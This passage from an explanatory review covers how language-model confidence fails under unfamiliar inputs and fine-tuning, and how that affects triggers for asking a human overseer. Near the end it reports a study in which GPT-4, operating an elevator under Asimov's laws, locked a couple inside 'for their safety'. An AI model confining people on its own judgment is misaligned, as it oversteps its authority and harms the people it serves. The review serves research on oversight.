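where *P*(*c* | *x*) is the total probability of the answers in group *c*. When token probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose an agent answers ten times which table holds the old test records, in ten different wordings. Six answers name the table "orders_test", three name "orders_old" and one names "orders_tmp". The semantic entropy is

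−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits.

If all ten answers had named "orders_test", the entropy would be 0. Counting every wording as a separate answer would give log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits in both cases, so it would not distinguish an agent that keeps changing its answer from one that only varies its phrasing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, biology, web searches and simple mathematics, using 2023 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse still on datasets it had not been trained on. Semantic entropy needs no training on marked answers, which is an advantage for a trigger meant to work in new situations. It can raise false alarms if it groups answers too finely. In one example, the model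 sometimes gave a full date and sometimes only the year, and the method treated these as different answers.

### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers vary, so it misses errors the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and designed the method to detect only wrong answers that change from sample to sample.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They tested each signal separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

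| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy went from being the best training-free signal to performing no better than chance. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

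A second model helped because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The guard models in the MOOD study, which shared their training data and starting point, mostly failed together, so the second model should come from a different developer.

Many new situations would lead to self-consistent errors. If the agent has no information that another firm uses the test records, all ten samples will propose the same deletion. If it always interprets "old" as "more than a year old", the semantic entropy of the user's instruction is also 0.

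A model can also be confidently wrong about something it has learned. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge, and found that between 9% and 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Errors can therefore occur without low confidence. Low confidence is also not a sure sign of novelty, because a model can be familiar with coin tosses and still be unsure how a coin will land.

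### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and take the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (*n*<sub>m</sub>/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so

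ECE = ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

All of the calibration error comes from the confident answers. That matters for a trigger, because the ECE could also be 0.10 if only the doubtful answers were poorly calibrated.

A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but any confidence threshold would send either all of its cases to the overseer or none. The perfect score also applies only to the kind of data it was measured on. If the model moves to a domain where it is right only 20% of the time and still reports 70%, its ECE rises to 0.50, and a trigger that requests human input below 60% confidence never fires.

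The Brier score penalizes such a model. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model that always reports 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on the familiar questions. A model that gave 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones would score 0.

### Why some classifiers grow more confident with distance

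*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for a common type of neural network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose a classifier labels records "test" or "live" from a single number *x*. In training, the test records lay around −1 and the live ones around 1. The network has learned the logits

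*z*<sub>live</sub> = max(0, 2*x*) and *z*<sub>test</sub> = max(0, −2*x*).

For positive *x*, the softmax function turns these into a confidence in "live" of

1/(1 + e<sup>−2*x*</sup>).

At *x* = 1, in the middle of the live training records, the network's confidence in "live" is 88%. At *x* = 3 it is 99.8%. At *x* = 10, where there were no training records of either kind, the network gives "test" a probability of about 1 in 500 million. No training data supports that figure, which comes from extending a straight line that fitted the data near *x* = 1.

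Larger ReLU networks behave the same way far enough from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and its logits are linear functions of the input within each one. An input moved far enough in a fixed direction enters a last region and stays there. In that region, the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to distance, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in a region.

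Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, does not prevent this. It divides all logits by a constant *T*, which engineers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. With *T* = 2, the classifier above would reach at *x* = 20 the confidence it used to reach at *x* = 10. Rejecting low-confidence inputs fails too, because these inputs far from the training data have high confidence. Hein and colleagues showed that a network can avoid the problem if its outputs depend on distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all logits shrink towards 0 and confidence becomes equal across the classes.

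The researchers multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the dataset. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images because some pixel values exceeded the maximum brightness. When the researchers forced the values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. Ordinary photos unlike the training data produced less extreme confidence. A classifier trained on photos of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 80% on photos of house numbers, compared with 95% on photos of the kind it was trained on.

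### Why the theorem does not carry over to language models

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up that way. A strange text is far from the training data because it combines familiar tokens in unusual ways, rather than because its input values are large.

Most language models also rescale their last internal activations to a standard size before computing logits. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) proves that this final normalization keeps the output within a fixed limit for every input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a similar result for extremely wide networks with a normalization layer anywhere inside. In that paper's one-dimensional tests, the output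 of a plain ReLU network continued the trend at the edge of its training data indefinitely, while the outputs of networks with normalization soon leveled off.

However, a model with limited logits can still be 99.995% confident if the limit allows a gap of 10 between two options. Outputs that level off can also be badly wrong. Naim and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a mathematical function from examples in the prompt. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 on functions like those in training. It rose to 4.29 when the coefficients could be up to five times as large, although the examples still determined the answer exactly. Removing the final normalization did not fix this.

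There is also evidence that confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions tended to move towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best guess for a model that cannot see its input, which for a classifier is the share of each label in the training data. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs matching the patterns in the network's weights less well, so that the signal weakens from layer to layer and the output depends mostly on the network's built-in constants. The pattern did not hold in every case, and it failed for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the model.

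This doesn't contradict the theorem. Hein and colleagues made inputs larger, which strengthens the signal, while Kang and colleagues used distortions and changes of style, which weaken it. Distortions and changes of style are probably closer to what an agent will meet.

But a constant prediction has low confidence only if the training labels were mixed. If 95% of an agent's training cases called for going ahead, an agent that reverted to the constant would go ahead with 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues made use of this reversion by training models to predict the reward of each choice, with 1 point for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. When the input gives no information about the label, abstaining has the highest expected reward, so it became the default on strange inputs. Developers of agents could try something similar with asking for help, although it might not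 work for a change as slight as a second firm using the same records.

### Calibration under shift before large language models

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the standard early measurement in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on increasingly altered inputs. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty.

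Good calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration on altered data. On one set of small photos, an ordinary classifier had a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127 across the distortions. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.049, and averaging an ensemble of ten models reduced it to 0.037. On the worst quarter of distortions, ECE was at least 0.288 for the ordinary classifier, 0.180 with temperature scaling and 0.110 for the ensemble. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse.

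A test on DNA sequences came closer to the conditions in which a trigger would operate. The classifier had learned ten classes of bacteria, and the test included 60 classes it had never seen, for which any answer was wrong. Even with the ensemble, the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. A trigger that requested human input only when confidence fell below 90% would have missed all of those errors.

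### Language models on unfamiliar tasks

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on a 52-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on trivia questions alone to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They then tested its predictions on other tasks and compared them with those of a model they had trained on arithmetic, story completion and programming as well as trivia.

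| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |

 

On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia still ranked the questions well by confidence, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its confidence levels were wrong, and its Brier score was more than four times as high as after wider training. On story completion, the ranking was poor too, because the model gave low confidence to nearly everything.

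The direction of the error was also unpredictable. The model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on new tasks, which would lead to needless requests for human input. After training on all four tasks, it became overconfident on a fifth, school mathematics problems, which would lead to missed cases where human input was needed.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) found the same difficulty with thresholds. It tested a probe that reads a video-language model's activations to judge whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar kinds of data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, its judgments were right 13.8% of the time with the old threshold and 86.8% with one chosen for the new data. The probe's signal was still useful, but a trigger that kept the old threshold would have been wrong in most cases.

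*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used one dataset to set thresholds for when a model may answer, then applied them to another. On multiple-choice questions, the model answered 28.8% when the threshold came from a different dataset, compared with 69.5% when it came from the same one. When a threshold was moved between two sets of open questions, the model answered none. The paper attributes these results to differences between the datasets, but on the open questions, thresholds set on the second dataset's own examples did no better, so the move cannot be the whole explanation there. In both cases the model erred on the cautious side by answering too few questions.

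In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), by contrast, the main problem for Mistral-7B on unfamiliar data was overconfidence.

Training for better calibration helps to some extent. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to report calibrated confidence, and the improvement carried over to science and trivia questions. Some rival methods also had low ECE but predicted errors poorly, much like the model that always reports 70%. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used agreement between a model's answers to calibrate its confidence. When the calibration and test questions were in different groups of languages, ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But a variant that did very well on familiar data was worse than token probabilities when the mathematics dataset changed, consistent with the 2019 findings.

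Most of these measurements come from fairly small models, and the largest models may do better. Developers seldom publish the figures that would show whether they do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

A company can adjust a confidence threshold once it has marked answers from the new domain, but it won't get any if the trigger never fires there. It can collect some by also sending the overseer a small random sample of confident actions. If an agent reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time in a new domain, 20 such checks would find about six errors instead of the expected one.

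## How fine-tuning distorts confidence

Confidence can also go wrong on familiar questions, because post-training changes the probabilities a model learned in pre-training. In the best-known early case, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that the pre-trained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six open-weight models. It compared each pre-trained model with its post-trained version on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), with the post-trained models tested in their usual chat format.

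| Model | Accuracy, pre-trained | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, pre-trained | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

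After fine-tuning, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.158 on average. Most of that increase (0.131) appeared even without the chat format, so fine-tuning itself is the main cause.

### Why pre-training gives calibrated probabilities

In pre-training, a model pays a penalty of −log *p* when it gives probability *p* to the token that actually came next. Suppose it gives 90% to a kind of answer that is right 70% of the time. Its average penalty is

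−(0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1) = 0.76.

If the model lowered its probability to 70%, the average penalty would fall to 0.61, the lowest possible value. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in general form. If a simple rescaling of a model's probabilities would reduce the penalty, training has not finished, so a well-trained model should have little to gain from rescaling.

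Kalai and colleagues also proved that even a calibrated pre-trained model must get some arbitrary facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say it doesn't know these birthdays, but several features of post-training discourage it from doing so.

### Rewarding right answers

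Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the answers it produces and not for how well its probabilities match the facts. Suppose an agent has to choose between two tables to delete, and on the information it has, table A is the right one 60% of the time. If it picks A with probability *π* and gets 1 point for a right choice, its average reward is

0.6*π* + 0.4(1 − *π*) = 0.4 + 0.2*π*.

This is highest when *π* is 1, so training pushes the agent towards 100% confidence in a choice that is right 60% of the time. Training it to predict the right table would have pushed its confidence towards 60% instead.

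In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for whole responses. If nothing in the objective preserves variety, a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. They present this as the only kind of optimum, but a model that spread its probability over several correct responses would earn just as much. The proof therefore shows that the reward does not discourage extreme confidence, but not that extreme confidence is inevitable.

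They also measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems whose answers software can check. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Across five mathematics tests, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, but a version of ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. An improvement in ECE can therefore hide growing overconfidence in the answers that are still wrong.

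### Rewarding what people prefer

Developers also train models on human preferences. In one common method, people pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense cite work by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often favor confident responses whether or not they are correct. A model trained on such scores learns to sound confident.

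Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a preferred response *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected one *y*<sub>l</sub>, it minimizes

−log σ(*β* log(*r*(*y*<sub>w</sub>)/*r*(*y*<sub>l</sub>))),

where *r*(*y*) is the response's current probability divided by its probability before this training, *β* is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses, and for any single pair it keeps falling as that ratio grows. As Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong*, nothing in this objective ties a response's probability to how often such responses are right.

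### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models also encourages guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 8 right, so it scores 68 despite giving 32 wrong answers.

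They propose that tests state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is more than 0 only when *p* is above *t*. With a target of 75%, each error costs 3 points. The first model still scores 60, but the second scores 68 − 96 = −28. This is Chow's rule in another form, with a threshold of 1 − *t*.

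Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which evaluates coding agents by checking whether a proposed change to a program passes the program's tests. An agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted would score nothing.

This argument concerns incentives and does not measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from test scores. Developers can also change training rewards without waiting for the tests to change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists several training methods that reward abstention separately from right and wrong answers, but notes that evaluation remains mostly binary.

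### Fine-tuning one model in different ways

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data, because comparing finished models can't separate the effects of different training methods. The data covered seven tasks, including yes/no questions, school mathematics and trivia. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label for tasks with fixed labels, and used a variant of P(True) for the others.

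| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, gave much better calibration than the other two methods. But the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and it was worse calibrated (ECE 0.163) than any fine-tuned version. The experiment therefore shows that supervised training can repair calibration and that more reinforcement learning mostly does not. It does not show that reinforcement learning caused the original damage. The training data also included questions about whether an answer was correct, for the same seven tasks used in testing, so it is unclear how well the repair would hold on other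 tasks.

The effect also depends on when someone measures confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics in three ways and measured how concentrated its token probabilities were at different points. Before any reasoning, this concentration had an AUROC of 0.594 for predicting whether the original model would solve a problem. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC was 0.320, so the model tended to be more confident about problems it would fail. Three of the four test sets contain only a few dozen problems each, but the largest, with 500, showed the same reversal (0.613 to 0.255).

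Confidence measured over the whole reasoning gave the opposite result. The researchers had each model attempt every problem many times, then took a majority vote among the 10% of attempts with the highest confidence. Compared with a vote among all attempts, this raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the model trained on a stronger model's written solutions. A trigger for an agent trained with reinforcement learning might therefore work better if it measures confidence after the agent has reasoned about a plan and before the agent carries it out.

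### Confidence in the model's own answers

Post-trained models learn to play the assistant in a conversation, and this role affects their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one version the answer appeared as the assistant's own earlier message, and in another, with otherwise the same wording, it came from the user.

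The models were more confident in answers presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured P(True), 18 when the model stated a percentage and 27 when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". The differences ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages to 46 for Qwen3 30B on the verbal scale.

As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. This lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method. However, they tested all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and any general drop in confidence would have improved the scores. The remedy may help less with an agent whose proposals are mostly right. Still, software could easily show the model an agent's planned deletion as someone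 else's proposal and ask whether it is correct.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Overconfidence matters most when no answer is possible. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions a model should not answer directly. Some of these questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others omit essential information. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A response counted as abstention if it expressed doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

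Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary post-trained models they came from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects of much of their training, and often invented the missing information.

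The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly improved abstention, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced it. On questions with missing context, however, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few such questions. If so, developers could fix the problem by adding more.

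Allowing one of the reasoning models up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones to some extent, but fail to abstain explicitly.

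A trigger could therefore look for doubt in the reasoning as well as in the answer. That would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms, especially with models trained to question themselves repeatedly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention also helped models abstain when they should, and caused few needless abstentions, but they do not expect it to fix the underlying weakness. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their figures may not apply to current models.

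### What happens to the threshold

A company may choose a confidence threshold for one version of a model and keep it after further fine-tuning. Suppose an agent chooses between two commands, its confidence is never below 70%, and it asks the overseer whenever its confidence is below 90%. If fine-tuning then triples the gap between the two logits, a confidence of 70% becomes 92.7%, so the agent stops asking the overseer.

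In this example, recalibration fully repairs the trigger. Cases that used to get 90% now get 99.86%, so a threshold of 99.86% would stop the same cases as before. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out more generally that inflating every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged. As long as fine-tuning preserves the ranking of cases, the company only has to find the new threshold.

If a fine-tuned model gives 99% confidence to two cases that used to get 70% and 95%, no threshold can separate them. Ordinary recalibration also can't fix the reversed ranking that Li, Du and colleagues found in confidence measured before reasoning, because it keeps higher scores higher. A company could reverse the scores and ask for human input when confidence is high, but it would first need labeled cases to discover the reversal. Ma and colleagues found milder damage from reinforcement learning,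 which lowered the average AUROC of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.609 to 0.532 and that of its token probabilities from 0.796 to 0.749.

Extreme confidence makes a trigger hard to adjust, even where the ranking is useful. Xie and colleagues tested this with a trigger that searched for documents, instead of asking a person, whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. They compared Qwen3-4B before and after supervised fine-tuning.

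| Threshold | Share of questions searched, original model | Share searched after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 57.6% |
| 0.9 | 30.6% | 83.5% |

The original model's confidence was mostly close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changed little. If an overseer had time for only 5% of the questions, no threshold in the table would have brought the rate down that far. Even at 0.01, the trigger fired on 21.5% of questions. However, the original model's searches were about as useful as the fine-tuned model's. When each model searched about a fifth of the time, accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points for the original and 8.3 for the fine-tuned version.

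### Recalibrating a finished model

Temperature scaling is the repair that needs the least computation, and it doesn't change the model's answers, so accuracy stays the same. How well it works depends on the data engineers use to fit it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* tested it on four post-trained models answering multiple-choice questions and compared it with CALM, a method that fine-tunes the model to spread its probability more evenly. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

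| Model | No correction | Scaling fitted on similar questions | Scaling fitted on other data | CALM trained on other data | CALM's effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 | −2.35 points |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 | +0.25 points |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 | −0.75 points |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 | −8.20 points |

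Scaling improved every model on similar questions, but on other data it made two of the four worse than no correction. CALM held up better when the data changed, but Mistral lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. Neither method is safe for a trigger in an unfamiliar domain unless someone has checked it there.

Another option is to train a separate classifier to predict which answers are right. Ma and colleagues tried this on their model after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the classifier's ECE was about the same as that of the token probabilities (0.363, compared with 0.370), and its AUROC was lower (0.642, compared with 0.736). Because the classifier used only statistics about the generated tokens, these results don't support their conclusion that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representations. A probe that reads the internal activations might do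 better.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward calibration during reinforcement learning. But if the reward depends only on whether stated confidence matches the outcome, a model can get a perfect score by always answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports similar results. Accuracy fell to zero both with a reward based only on the Brier score, where ECE was 0.05, and with one based only on log loss, where ECE was 0.005.

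RLCR avoids that outcome by rewarding a good Brier score as well as right answers. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, their measure of overconfidence was 0.510 when training rewarded only correctness and 0.214 with RLCR, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. They explain the drop with a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident and is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A change to the model that makes right answers more likely then also raises its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

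The paper's method, DCPO, trains the model's answers and its stated confidence separately. The model first writes its reasoning and answer, then states its confidence. The correctness reward applies only to the first part. The reward for the second part depends on how close the stated confidence is to a target that combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's eight attempts at the problem that were right. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests, using stated confidence.

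| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Rewarding correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The model trained only for correctness was 60.4% accurate when it did not have to state its confidence, so DCPO caused essentially no loss of accuracy. The method also worked on programming problems after training on programming. But in both cases the tests resembled the training data, so they do not show whether the model would state lower confidence in a new kind of situation.

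Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning is simpler, and Xie and colleagues recommend it. The choice of training examples affects accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy on such problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training it on its own correct solutions instead raised accuracy to 94.6%.

Developers can also reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) gave models partial credit for saying "I don't know" and found that moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

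### Models in late 2026

There appear to be no published calibration scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading public models of December 2026. Results for slightly older or smaller models vary widely.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Some of the questions were unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Random guessing with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so post-training does not always produce overconfidence.

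*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from evidence and found sharp differences between two newer models. The published figures are enough to calculate what would happen if each model referred every answer below 90% confidence to an overseer.

| Model and evidence | Wrong answers | Wrong answers referred | Right answers referred |
|---|---|---|---|
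| Claude Fable 5, clean evidence | 13 | 8 | 18 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5, buried evidence | 23 | 14 | 23 of 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean evidence | 21 | 0 | 0 of 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried evidence | 26 | 4 | 1 of 97 |

With clean evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 of its answers, so this trigger would never have fired. With Claude Fable 5, the same trigger would have caught about 60% of the errors, but it would also have referred roughly a fifth of the right answers to a human. The samples are small, and a higher threshold might work better for GPT-5.6 Sol.

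OpenAI's GPT-6 models were overconfident too. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol had an ECE of 0.157 and GPT-6 Luna 0.187 when judging whether texts contained false or unsupported statements. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on legal questions, some of which had no correct option. It chose an option on 60% of those, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Abstaining below 90% confidence removed many of these errors, but finding the right threshold required labeled data.

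Better calibration would not necessarily make these models' requests for help more useful. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option directly, on medical questions. GPT-6 Sol had at least 90% confidence in 180 of its 237 wrong answers, while Jev had that much confidence in 48 of its 346. Yet for a given level of accuracy, a hospital could not have accepted more answers from Jev than from GPT-6 Sol without review, because Jev's lower confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better than GPT-6 Sol's confidence did.

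## Recognising that a request has more than one reading

Confidence would be a poor signal of ambiguity even if it were perfectly calibrated, because ambiguity comes from the request rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. An agent told to delete old records could take "old" to mean "more than a year old", correctly identify every such record, and still delete the wrong ones. To notice the ambiguity, the agent has to consider other readings of the request.

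### Four kinds of unclear request

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Several readings | "Delete the old test records", where "old" has two reasonable senses | The user says which sense they meant |
| Missing information | "Delete the test records in the customer database", when the company has two customer databases | The user names the database, or the agent finds the name in a file |
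| Contradictory instructions | The user orders the agent to delete all test records, but company rules say to keep any record linked to an unpaid invoice, and some test records are | Someone with authority over both instructions decides which one wins |
| Unsettled concept | Staff copied real customers' details into a test table, and it is unclear whether these count as "test records" | Someone decides whether they count |

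The categories in the first two rows overlap, since a request that doesn't name a database has one reading for each database. But an agent can list two databases and compare them, whereas it cannot list every error message a user might have left out of a bug report.

When a concept is unsettled, as with Hart's toy car, the user may have no intention to report, so the agent is asking for a new decision. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of a model settling such a concept by itself. They told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm, but does not specify whether confinement counts as harm. A deadly virus was spreading, and a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown wanted to go to the lobby.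 GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their safety. It later let them out, reasoning that longer confinement risked doing more harm than good.

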